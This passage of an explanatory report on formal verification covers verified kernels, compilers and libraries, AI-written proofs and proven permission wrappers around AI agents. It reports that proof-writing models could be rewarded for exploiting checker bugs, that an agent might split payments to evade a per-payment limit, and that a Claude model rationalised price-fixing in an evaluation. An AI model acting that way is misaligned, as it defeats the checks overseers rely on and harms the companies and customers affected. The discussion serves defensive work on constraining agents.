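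| Cover for the rest | Coded processor, data checks, 5,000 tests | Integration tests, reviews | Simulation | On the Little Bird, encryption, safer languages and trial attacks |

The rows on size and effort can't be used to compare productivity. Line 14 comes out at about 12,000 lines per person-month and seL4 at 57, but a translation tool generated Matra's Ada code, and the 7.1 months exclude the work of writing the models. The seL4 theorem was also harder to prove, because every operation had to preserve invariants that all the others relied on. Counts can differ even for a single program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives CompCert 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler, a ratio of just over five, while other counts put the ratio at eight.

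Comparisons within one organisation are more useful. In the 1990s the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI verified instructions of a processor called the AAMP5. Miller puts the work at 308 hours for each of the eleven instructions they finished. On a second processor, with the same theorem prover, they needed about 38 hours for each of 57 instructions. Part of the saving came from the second processor being simpler and its designers having made it easy to verify. But the team also reused its libraries, and the designers had learned to write the specifications themselves. The first proven permission check at an AI company would probably also take far more work than the tenth.

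Rockwell Collins also compared model checking with testing by having separate teams examine the flight control software of a Lockheed Martin drone. The model-checking team found 12 errors. The testers spent almost 50% more time and found none. Miller admits that the testers did not run a comprehensive test programme, and three of the 12 errors were just features not yet included in the release. The result shows that model checking can find errors quickly, but not that comprehensive testing would have missed them.

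### Six conditions and their exceptions

All four projects concentrated on a part that engineers could separate from the rest, such as a kernel without drivers or a single C function. The part does not have to be small, because the kind of data it uses matters at least as much as the amount of code. Rockwell Collins model-checked the software that decides what appears on an airliner's cockpit displays. It had 16,117 basic blocks in five components, one of which could reach 1.5 × 10³⁷ states. The engineers checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions. The model checker could handle huge sets of states together because the software used only true-or-false values and short lists of options.

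A stable requirement helps because proofs can take a lot of work to change, as they did on seL4. Yet the cockpit display software sometimes changed daily, and by the end of the project its developers were checking its properties after every design change, because a tool could translate each new design for the model checker in minutes. However, Donaldson reports that just renaming a variable can make an automatic solver fail on a proof it previously completed. Engineers on Amazon's verified authorisation engine, which checks permissions, found that such failures eventually delayed deployments.

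A metro train can stop if something goes wrong, but an aircraft in flight has no such safe state. Airbus proved its functions anyway, so a proof does not require a safe state. A safe state matters when an assumption fails during operation, and without one Airbus has to rule out more problems before take-off.

Being able to observe a system's inputs and outputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof. The ACAS X theorem concerns the true positions of two aircraft, which no sensor measures exactly, and the researchers got round this by assuming perfect sensors. At Rockwell Collins, engineers could observe every input and output of a program that calculates commands for a drone's six control surfaces, but the program did non-linear arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which their tools could not handle. They converted the numbers to integers and lost precision. The analysis found five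 design errors but could not guarantee that there were no others.

Designing for proof from the start made line 14 and seL4 easier to verify. But SACEM's engineers proved existing code, and RATP's PERF method is meant for finished software. Both approaches require code that is simple enough to analyse, so a developer who wants to add a proof later still has to keep the code simple.

The remaining condition is that every assumption in a proof has a separate mechanism to check it. Line 14 came closest to meeting this condition, with its coded processor and data checks. seL4's developers finished their proofs without a comparable check on the cache-management code, and later had to correct faults there. A team can complete a proof without checking its assumptions, but the software may then fail where it depends on them.

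### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) focuses on these places. The team studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even when a server crashes or a message arrives late. The team read the code and tested it with duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and similar problems. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months.

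Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the proven code to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Verdi, for example, used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but a client could put a line break inside the name of an item it requested. The server then treated the rest of the name as a second command. It sent two answers where the client expected one, so later requests got the wrong answers. The proven protocol had handled both commands correctly. An AI agent's wrapper could have the same fault if text written by the model turned one approved action into two.

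Another bug made Verdi delete its old backup before writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A third affected code that a tool had generated from the proven source. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory and crashed while listing the requests the first had missed. The proof did not cover memory use. Airbus uses StackAnalyzer to prevent this kind of failure.

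Two bugs were in specifications. One was in IronFleet's, which did not require the code to carry out each request only once if the network delivered it twice. The code did this anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the relevant notion of correctness differently. Even so, the proof did not guarantee the protection to users who expected it.

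The other three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a prover that crashed because some of its libraries were incompatible. The build program stopped reading at a line that reported no errors, before the message about the crash, so it accepted every program as verified, including one that asserted a false statement.

The team also searched specifically for bugs in the proven protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none.

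### Compilers and cryptographic libraries

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had found a similar pattern in CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

Six of the CompCert bugs were in its unverified front end, which reads the program before the proven passes begin. One affected a test of whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but CompCert's code produced false because it compared the numbers as if neither could be negative. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of a processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available. The model did not include this limit,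 but the assembler rejected the instruction.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimisation passes of all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's, which had proofs. After they found bugs in CompCert's front end, its main developer extended the proofs to cover some of that code. Yang's team then spent about six CPU-years testing the new version and found no case in which it generated wrong code.

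Bugs continued to appear outside the proofs. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviewed the problems known by then and found none in the verified parts. Most of the bugs were in the last step, which writes out the assembly instructions. In one case, CompCert printed the inputs of a rarely used instruction in the wrong order. Some specifications were also wrong about which registers (the processor's own storage slots) certain operations overwrite. These mistakes did no harm at the time because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that used them, proved it correct and still produced wrong code.

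Monniaux and Boulmé think systematic tests would help with the printing errors. They add that academics give a lot of attention to other parts of the trusted base where nobody had found such bugs.

The newest study of this kind, Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), is more critical. It describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose makers advertise formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Three were in specifications, and the last was a false proof. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library but thought Amazon managed them better, partly because it documents the limits of its proofs and reruns the proofs automatically.

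The libraries' makers dispute some of the criticism. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that nobody had found a bug in their verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, responded by citing two errors in a mathematical specification and one in a proof that the documentation called complete. They disagree partly about whether a specification counts as verified code, but this matters less to a user, who needs the code, specification and proofs all to be right. Symbolic Software also reports that the build system did not check proofs by default and so accepted false ones, much as IronFleet's build system had nine years earlier.

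Bhargavan's own figures for an older library, HACL*, show a similar pattern. The library has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers found errors in the specifications twice, while users found bugs in the unverified C more often than that.

### Where to look for faults

The three studies that counted bugs give this distribution, leaving out a handful of crashes in CompCert:

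| Study | Unproven code or its interface | Specifications and models | Proofs and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert only | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Kobeissi | 9 | 3 | 1 |

These numbers depend on where the researchers looked and are not failure rates. Fonseca and colleagues, for instance, left out faults in the operating system and hardware. But the pattern makes sense, because one mistake is enough to make unproven code fail, while proven code violates a property it is supposed to have only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tool misses it. This protection disappears if someone copies the specification from the code, as RATP feared on SACEM.

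Reviewers can therefore concentrate on a small part of the system. In the distributed systems, the faulty interfaces, specifications and auxiliary tools typically totaled a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for them that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Some tests send duplicated or reordered messages to the shim layer. Others check that the verifier rejects false statements.

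Their tests also damage the proven code on purpose. For the payment function, an engineer could delete the comparison with £100 and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not contain the limit. On IronFleet, the tool made random changes until it had disabled the protection against duplicates without breaking the proof. This took an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another, so an engineer who knows which protections matter would save a lot of time by removing them directly.

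*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a more recent test, which ran random inputs through a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. According to a jmason.ie post of the same title (2026), which quotes the results, 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the application's own code. They did reveal two bugs outside the proofs, one of which was a buffer overflow in the runtime system of Lean, the language the library is written in.

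Proof checkers have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé note that Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert, had averaged about one critical bug a year. They were not very worried, because an honest author is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident and prove something false without noticing. Donaldson likewise doubts that faults in verification tools are a serious danger in practice, although Csmith helped find fifty in Frama-C, the toolbox that Airbus uses.

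That reasoning is weaker when the author of a proof is a language model. Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof could also reward it for exploiting a bug in the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that a researcher found such a bug in Lean in July 2026 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another bug that did get past this procedure. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this second bug, but the researcher who found it wrote a proof that also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a bogus proof of that theorem because of yet another bug. A safety case that relies on AI-written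 proofs should therefore name the checker's version and use at least one independent checker, although two checkers can both be wrong.

### What the published record leaves out

The published record can show that a certain kind of proof is possible, but it is a poor guide to the chance that a new project will succeed, because companies and researchers mostly publish the proofs they finish. The four engineering cases would represent a success rate of 67% if two similar projects had failed unreported, but only 9% if forty had, and nobody knows which is closer. Some successes are missing too because, as Miller points out, companies have less reason than researchers to publicise their methods.

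Outsiders checked some of the cases. RATP tested Matra's software on line 14, and professional attackers tested the Little Bird. The ACAS X researchers examined a table that other people had designed, and they published its failures. The evidence for Airbus's savings is the weakest because it comes from Airbus itself.

RATP is also unusual in having reported that it gave up on B for its interlockings. For every interlocking project that Bonvoisin lists between 2009 and 2013, the developers used a model checker and Petri nets, which are diagrams that show how events change a system's state. B remained in use for train control. The obstacles on the interlockings were an unfamiliar language and a lack of suppliers who used it, which had little to do with mathematics. An AI developer could run into the same difficulty if the engineers who maintain a wrapper cannot read its specification.

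It is also hard to measure how much more reliable proofs make software. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems and 12 in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that a fair comparison would give another technique the same resources as verification and see which produced the more reliable software. The verified systems were also prototypes with few features, while the unverified ones had many users who could report bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals.

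A perfect proof of the protocols, the most difficult part, would still have left about 98% of the bugs in the sample. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols and 390 were in management tools and in the code that stores data on each server.

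## Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries

The developers of seL4 spent 11 person-years proving their kernel correct. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, published proofs that Anthropic's language model, Claude, had written about 123 open-source libraries. A library is a collection of functions that other programs reuse, for example to read images or unpack compressed files.

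Kleppmann had predicted ten months earlier that AI would change the economics of verification. The project suggests he was right about the cost of writing proofs, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of writing specifications, because Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from existing tests.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) explains that the libraries all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a string of bytes to some of a library's functions. A tool called a fuzzer runs the test repeatedly with random or slightly altered inputs and reports any that make it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned such tests into theorems that cover every input instead of only the inputs tried.

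Suppose a file starts with one byte that gives the length of a name, and the name follows. A library function reads it like this:

```
read_name(data, size):
    char name[64]
    if size < 1:  return
    n = data[0]
    if n > size - 1:  return
    copy n bytes from data+1 into name
```

The fuzz test calls this function on whatever bytes it receives. The theorem is that the test program exits normally, without a memory error, for every string of bytes below a certain size. To prove it, Claude would have to show that *n* is at most 64 when the program reaches the last line, because the array has room for only 64 bytes. But a byte can be as large as 255, and the earlier checks guarantee only that the file contains *n* more bytes. The proof fails because, given a 66-byte file that starts with the number 65, the function writes one byte past the end of the array.

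A fuzzer would find this bug almost at once, since about three quarters of random files of 256 bytes or more trigger it. But if the function continued only after a four-byte checksum matched, random bytes would get through about once in four billion tries, while the proof would still fail.

The next step is to repair the code, here by adding a line that rejects names longer than 64 bytes. Claude patched some of the libraries before it could finish their proofs, and Anthropic reports that the work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. In those cases the theorem applies only to the patched version, so anyone who still runs the old one has the bug and isn't covered by the proof. A proof can also succeed when a patch breaks the library. If Claude had changed *read_name* to return immediately for every file, the proof would still have succeeded. Somebody therefore has to run the library's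 ordinary tests to check that it still works.

Claude proved its theorems about the compiled programs, not the source code. In machine code, the last line of *read_name* could become a loop that writes one byte on each pass. The proof needs an invariant, such as "the number of bytes copied so far is at most *n*". The loop starts another pass only if that number is less than *n*, and after the patch *n* is at most 64, so every write stays inside the array. To state this precisely, the team needed a mathematical model of what each processor instruction does to the registers and memory. It also needed a model of Linux, which gives the program its memory and input.

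A proof about the compiled program does not rely on the compiler being correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that one processor model works for every programming language, whereas proofs about source code need a separate model for each language. The drawback is that a different compiler, or the same compiler with different settings, produces different instructions, and the old proof does not apply to them even if the source code is unchanged.

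### What the guarantee covers

The proofs cover 239 test programs, or entry points. EconoTimes describes the proven property as the program exiting normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Assertions are checks that programmers put in the code to stop it when something has gone wrong. The programs have a single thread and run on a RISC-V processor in the modelled Linux environment, and the guarantee holds for every input under 64 MB.

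Each library has about two test programs on average, and functions that no test program calls have no proof. An application might also call a library's functions in an order that no test uses. As with Astrée's checks at Airbus, a library that returns wrong answers without crashing still passes.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, not RISC-V. Anthropic and Theorem also used musl, a simple C library (the set of basic functions that nearly every C program relies on), while most Linux systems use glibc. A user with an ordinary PC therefore has good evidence about the source code of a proven library, but no theorem about the program on their machine.

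The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began working on this gap in mid-September 2026. Six weeks later they published what they believe is the first proof to cover a run of an x86 program that uses glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit x86, one specific model |
| C library | musl | glibc |
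| Proof assistant | Rocq (formerly Coq) | Lean |
| Scale | 239 test programs | Complete runs of one program, plus smaller results |
| Property | Normal exit on every input under 64 MB | A specified ending for every run that reaches the main program |

Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, which contains separate, highly optimised versions of its functions for different processors. The function that checks whether two pieces of text are the same has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl on RISC-V. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and glibc calls it before the main program starts. According to Leip, a plain C program on x86 with glibc tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before that point as one on RISC-V with musl.

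Zellic's theorem also has gaps. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, although it limits what the program may do before that. It assumes that nothing outside interferes with the program and that requests to Linux for memory never fail, though they may well fail when the computer runs out of memory. So the result shows that such proofs are possible on common hardware, but Zellic has not repeated Anthropic's work on x86.

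A third project, from Google DeepMind, addressed a property much closer to what users want. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library.

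### Which costs fell

The amount of proof has grown greatly, although published counts differ. Smith's headline gives 180 million lines for the Anthropic and Theorem project, while Keles gives a billion. Even the lower figure averages about 750,000 lines per test program, nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof, which established much more than the absence of crashes. Kohli and Chaudhuri give more than three million lines for Signal, while EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million. Software checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, and their length matters mainly for computing costs.

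*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the Signal proofs took four weeks, and that DeepMind said such work had previously taken teams of experts years.

The most detailed figures on effort come from mathematics. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task that mathematicians had expected to take years. Dozens of agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. They produced about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a language model writes), or about 460 per line of the finished proof. In a smaller experiment, researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to prove in three days that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. A company might therefore not need a laboratory's budget to try something similar.

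The agents working on Fermat's theorem needed help. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a platform that recorded every theorem statement and the other statements it depended on. Software proofs have needed people too. Zellic combined AI models with expert guidance, and DeepMind's experts decided what the agents should prove. Anthropic and DeepMind also sell the models whose achievements they describe.

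Leip divides the remaining human work into two parts. Many projects can share the one-time work on the checker and the processor model. The statements about each program are much shorter than the proofs, but somebody has to get them right for each program.

That was easy for Fermat's theorem. Its statement fits on one line, Lean's main library of mathematics already contained a version, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved the same one. Anthropic and Theorem also had an easy case, because almost everyone wants libraries not to crash, and the fuzz tests already specified which functions to call. But no standard library contains the rule that an invoice assistant may spend at most £100 at a time. If a language model writes both that rule and the proof, the checker cannot show that it is the rule the company wanted.

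### When a false step becomes provable

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example from school mathematics. Suppose 3ˣ = 5. Then 3ˣ⁺² is 3ˣ × 3², which is 5 × 9 = 45. The researchers changed the 45 to 51 to make the step false, and asked Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, to formalise it. Kimina wrote, in effect:

```
for every natural number x,
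    if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51
```

This statement is true. The powers of 3 for natural numbers *x* are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. Disproving an "if … then" statement requires a case in which the first part is true and the second part is false, and here the first part is never true. Lean would therefore accept a proof of the statement, and would also accept one with 51 replaced by a million. When Kimina translated the correct step, it made *x* a real number. In that version *x* is about 1.46, and the answer has to be 45.

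The same thing could happen with the payment function. Suppose a model writes the permitted range of amounts backwards, as 1,000,000 ≤ *a* ≤ 0. No number is in that range, so the proof would succeed even for a function that approved every payment. An engineer can catch this mistake by checking that at least one amount, such as 5,000, satisfies all the assumptions. But this check would not reveal a range that was too narrow, such as 0 to 100 pence.

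Cornish and colleagues turned their example into a general test. They took correct steps from solutions to math problems, made a false version of each, and had eight AI systems translate both versions. An automatic prover then tried to prove or disprove every translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the AI system had probably "silently corrected" the error. The benchmark contains 12,784 correct steps, each paired with its false version.

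All four systems trained specifically for this task often corrected errors silently, and those that were best at translating correct steps did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it significantly less. The method can give only a lower bound on the number of bad translations, because a system that translated every correct step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1" would pass, although its output would not keep the original meaning.

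*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a tool that checks students' proofs. Human experts judged that the tool had mishandled 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the tool corrected it in translation despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Such corrections are particularly harmful in verification, where the specification should expose faulty programs.

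The results for software are no better. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) summarises three studies, including SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models describe real distributed systems in TLA+, a language for modelling them. When asked to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the paper on Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, the specifications scored almost 100% for syntax but about 46% for conformance to the real program.

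Another specification, of the ZooKeeper system, kept old votes that the real code overwrites. Suppose three servers elect a leader. A and C each vote for themselves, while B votes for A and then switches to C. In the real code, C wins by two votes to one. In the faulty model, B's old vote still counts, so A and C have two votes each and both appear to win. This error would raise a false alarm, but a model can also leave out behaviour that causes a real failure.

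In the second study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. It got 89.5% of them to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of those that compiled had a different meaning from the original. The third study concerned Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language. Specifications written by language models left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Other language models that judged the specifications missed a quarter of these failures.

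A model that doesn't faithfully represent the code can still help find bugs, because a programmer can check each suspected bug in the real code. Tolmach and Klaus cite an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's software packages, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They consider this good news, but the fixes do not establish that the rest of the package is correct.

### How to catch a wrong specification

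Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, recommend using a conventional program to translate the code into the formal model wherever possible. Such a translator can contain mistakes, but correcting one of its rules corrects every translation that uses the rule, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time.

The Ethereum Foundation reviewed proofs of this kind about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. One tool had translated SP1's rules from Rust into Lean, and another had translated a maintained description of the RISC-V instructions, so neither translation depended on an AI's reading of the original. The review still lists both translators, the theorem statements and any axioms among the things a reader has to trust. Proofs about compiled programs don't require translating the source code, but Keles points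 out that the models of the processor and of Linux still need to be validated.

Engineers can also compare a model with real executions. In differential fuzzing, they run the model and the program on the same inputs and look for differences. This would reveal that a model of the payment function ignored overflow, but only if the inputs included one of the few amounts that cause it. SysMoBench's conformance scores suggest that comparison with real code catches many errors that syntax checks miss. Running a finished program also tests the parts that the proof doesn't cover, which is how a fuzzer found the buffer overflow beneath the verified version of zlib.

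DeepMind also tested its specification by putting two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. According to Schock, both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that this version was insecure. This is better evidence than another successful proof, because a specification that was too weak would have allowed the bugs. But two known bugs are a small sample, and they don't show whether the specification would exclude a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

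People still have to read the specification. Schock reports that on the Signal project they had to review only about 1% of the code. If this refers to the Lean code, 1% of 6.5 million lines is still 65,000 lines, far more than anyone can check as carefully as the single line that specifies the payment limit. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, stresses that an engineer's recorded approval of a formal requirement does not prove that it captures the original. He cites research showing that both experts and novices rely too much on automated systems, and that training alone does not prevent this.

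Replacing the human reader with a second language model would be cheaper, but the second model may well misread a requirement in the same way as the first. Tan also cites a study of more than 350 models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different companies.

Keles thinks making proofs easier to produce has also weakened an informal safeguard. When a proof took years, readers could assume that its authors had not spent them on a trivial property, and other researchers examined the result closely. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state what they verified, which properties they proved about it, and what they still trust. Anthropic and Theorem use the same property for all 239 test programs, so one careful review of its wording can cover them all. A wrapper around an AI agent might need separate rules for payments, files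 and passwords, and a reviewer would have to check each one.

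## Permission checks around AI agents

Moon and Varshney proved rules of this kind for an agentic framework, the software that passes a language model's requests to files and tools. As far as they know, nobody had done this before by deductive proof. They chose PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a graph of steps. At each step the model picks an action, and a loop in the framework carries it out or refuses it. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside one folder, may call only listed tools, and must stop after a fixed number of steps.

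### Every action a model could choose

The Dafny version of PocketFlow represents the language model as a function with no body. Its declaration specifies the type of value it returns but not how that value is produced, so a proof has to hold for every value of that type. If one possible action is to read a file, the proof must cover every file name, including names of files outside the permitted folder, and show that the loop blocks those reads.

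The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the model, so it stays valid if the developer retrains the model, replaces it with another company's or loses control of it to an attacker. How much protection the proof offers depends far more on which actions the developer approves. If the developer approves an action that runs any command on the computer, a proof can still show that the agent uses only approved actions, but that action could do almost anything.

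The proof compares two descriptions of the system. The abstract policy keeps track only of the files read, the tools called and the steps taken, and it allows only events that follow the rules. The operational model describes what the loop does with each action. Dafny proves three things about them:

- They start in matching states.
- Whenever the loop responds to an action, the abstract policy allows a matching response to the same action, and the two end in matching states again.
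- If the abstract response follows the rules, so does the loop's response.

The first states match and every step keeps them matching, so a run of any length matches a run that the abstract policy allows. Dafny separately proves that every run the abstract policy allows follows the rules.

Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs. The model that wrote the safety property saw only the framework's interface and a template. Moon and Varshney hid the code from it so that the specification wouldn't just repeat the code. Their pipeline then made two damaged versions of each proof, one with most of its invariant removed and one with a plausible mistake added. If Dafny still accepted a damaged version, the pipeline rejected the original proof.

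Moon and Varshney tried this on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. For comparison, they also ran the pipeline on each agent without hiding the code. Dafny proved every obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. They give no figure for the human work behind the pipeline.

One of the four runs produced an empty guarantee. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. The model with access to the code identified this mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call must be approved was then trivially true and did not restrict which documents the agent could read. The pipeline still accepted the specification because the damaged proofs failed,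 as they should. When the code was hidden, the model recorded each document as a tool call, and the rule worked. Moon and Varshney conclude that the pipeline also needs to check that each rule applies to something that can happen.

Dafny translates the verified loop into Python, and the resulting code was tested with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions. The trusted base includes this translation, the code that turns the model's text into a typed action, and the policy itself. The operational model leaves out concurrency, so the proof does not cover faults that arise when two requests overlap.

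### A spending cap over 24 hours

A limit on total spending needs memory, because whether a payment is acceptable depends on earlier ones. Suppose the invoice assistant may spend at most £1,000 in any 24 hours, using a bank credential that expires 72 hours after the company issues it. The payment function's state consists of a log, with the time and amount of every approved payment, and the credential's expiry time. Its rule is:

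```
pay(amount, now):
    recent = sum of the amounts in log
             with a time later than now - 24 hours
    if amount > 0 and now < expiry
       and recent + amount <= 1000:
        add (now, amount) to log
        send the payment to the bank
    else:
        refuse
```

Suppose the log shows payments of £400 at 10:00 on Monday and £500 at 18:00. At 09:00 on Tuesday the assistant asks to pay £200. Both earlier payments are less than 24 hours old, so the total would be £1,100 and the function refuses. If the assistant made the same request at 10:30, only the £500 would still count, so the total would be £700 and the function would approve.

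The invariant is that in every 24-hour period the amounts in the log add up to at most £1,000, and that every payment in the log is positive and earlier than the expiry time. (A period excludes its first instant, so two payments exactly 24 hours apart never fall in the same one.)

The proof is by induction on the number of requests. Before the first request the log is empty and every total is zero. Now suppose that the invariant holds and another request arrives. If the function refuses it, the log stays the same, so the invariant still holds. If the function approves an amount *a* at time *t*, it has checked that *a* is positive and that *t* is before the expiry time. For the cap, take any 24-hour period:

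- If the period does not include *t*, its total is the same as before, which was at most £1,000.
- If the period includes *t*, it started no earlier than 24 hours before *t*. Every other payment in it is therefore later than *t* − 24 hours, so the function counted it in *recent*. The period's total is at most *recent* + *a*, and the function has just checked that this is at most £1,000.

The argument relies on amounts being positive. If the log could contain a £500 refund as a negative amount, the function might approve £1,500 of payments straight afterwards, and the total for a period starting just after the refund would exceed the cap.

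The credential lasts 72 hours, or three 24-hour periods, so the assistant can spend at most £3,000 before somebody has to renew it. This limit holds even if the assistant tries to spend more.

A real program would not keep its log forever. Suppose it deletes entries once they are 24 hours old. To prove that this program refines the rule above, an engineer has to show that a deleted entry could never count again. This is true only if the clock never goes backwards, because otherwise a payment could become recent again after the program had deleted its entry. The proof fails until the engineer adds this assumption, which might otherwise have been overlooked.

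Several more assumptions connect the log with the company's money:

- The clock is right. If it jumps forward by a day, the function ignores everything it has approved so far and allows another £1,000. The times in the log still satisfy the invariant. The bank can limit the damage by checking the credential's expiry against its own clock.
- The function finishes checking and logging one request before it starts on the next, and the log survives a restart.
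- The assistant has no other way to pay. A kernel like seL4 can keep the bank credential out of its reach, but somebody still has to find out whether it can use a company card.
- The account data are correct. The function cannot tell whether an account number belongs to the right supplier. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give a similar example, in which a compromised directory returns the wrong address and the permission check correctly follows its rule. Like the track data on line 14, a list of suppliers needs checks of its own.

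### Which rules a wrapper can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on other runs the program might have produced. Every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later in the run can undo it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

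The monitor must also be able to prevent the forbidden step. A wrapper can therefore enforce a boundary property if every violation would show in a finite sequence of observed actions, ending with one that the wrapper can refuse. Some requirements for an office assistant illustrate this:

| Requirement | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends at most £1,000 in any 24 hours | Yes | The wrapper can refuse the payment that would exceed the cap |
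| The agent sends no messages after opening a confidential file | Yes | The wrapper only has to remember whether the agent has opened one |
| The agent eventually pays every approved invoice | No | However long it has waited, it could still pay tomorrow |
| The agent pays every invoice within 30 days | No | The violation shows on day 31, but the wrapper cannot stop time |
| The agent's messages reveal nothing about salaries | Not exactly | This depends on what it would have written if the salaries had been different |

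The expiry of a credential also involves time, but the wrapper can enforce it, because only a payment can break the rule.

Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, and some of these may be buried deep in the system. The monitor also has to be isolated from the program it watches.

For requirements like the one about salaries, a wrapper can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as blocking all messages, even harmless ones, once the agent has opened the payroll. But a wrapper that refuses everything satisfies every safety property, so a proof that a wrapper is safe needs to come with evidence that the agent can still do its work.

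Agents can also do harm through actions that are each permitted. Sometimes a better rule can prevent this. For example, an agent could get round a limit on each payment by splitting a £5,000 invoice into 51 payments, but it could not get round a cap on the total. Price-fixing is harder to prevent. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 mentions that Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing in a business evaluation, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. A wrapper around a shop's pricing tool could check only the price the agent set, such as £4.99, and an honest agent might choose the same price without any understanding with a competitor. The company could forbid messages to competitors or restrict prices to a certain range, but it would lose some legitimate business and still might not prevent price-fixing.

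### Cedar: a proven model and tested code

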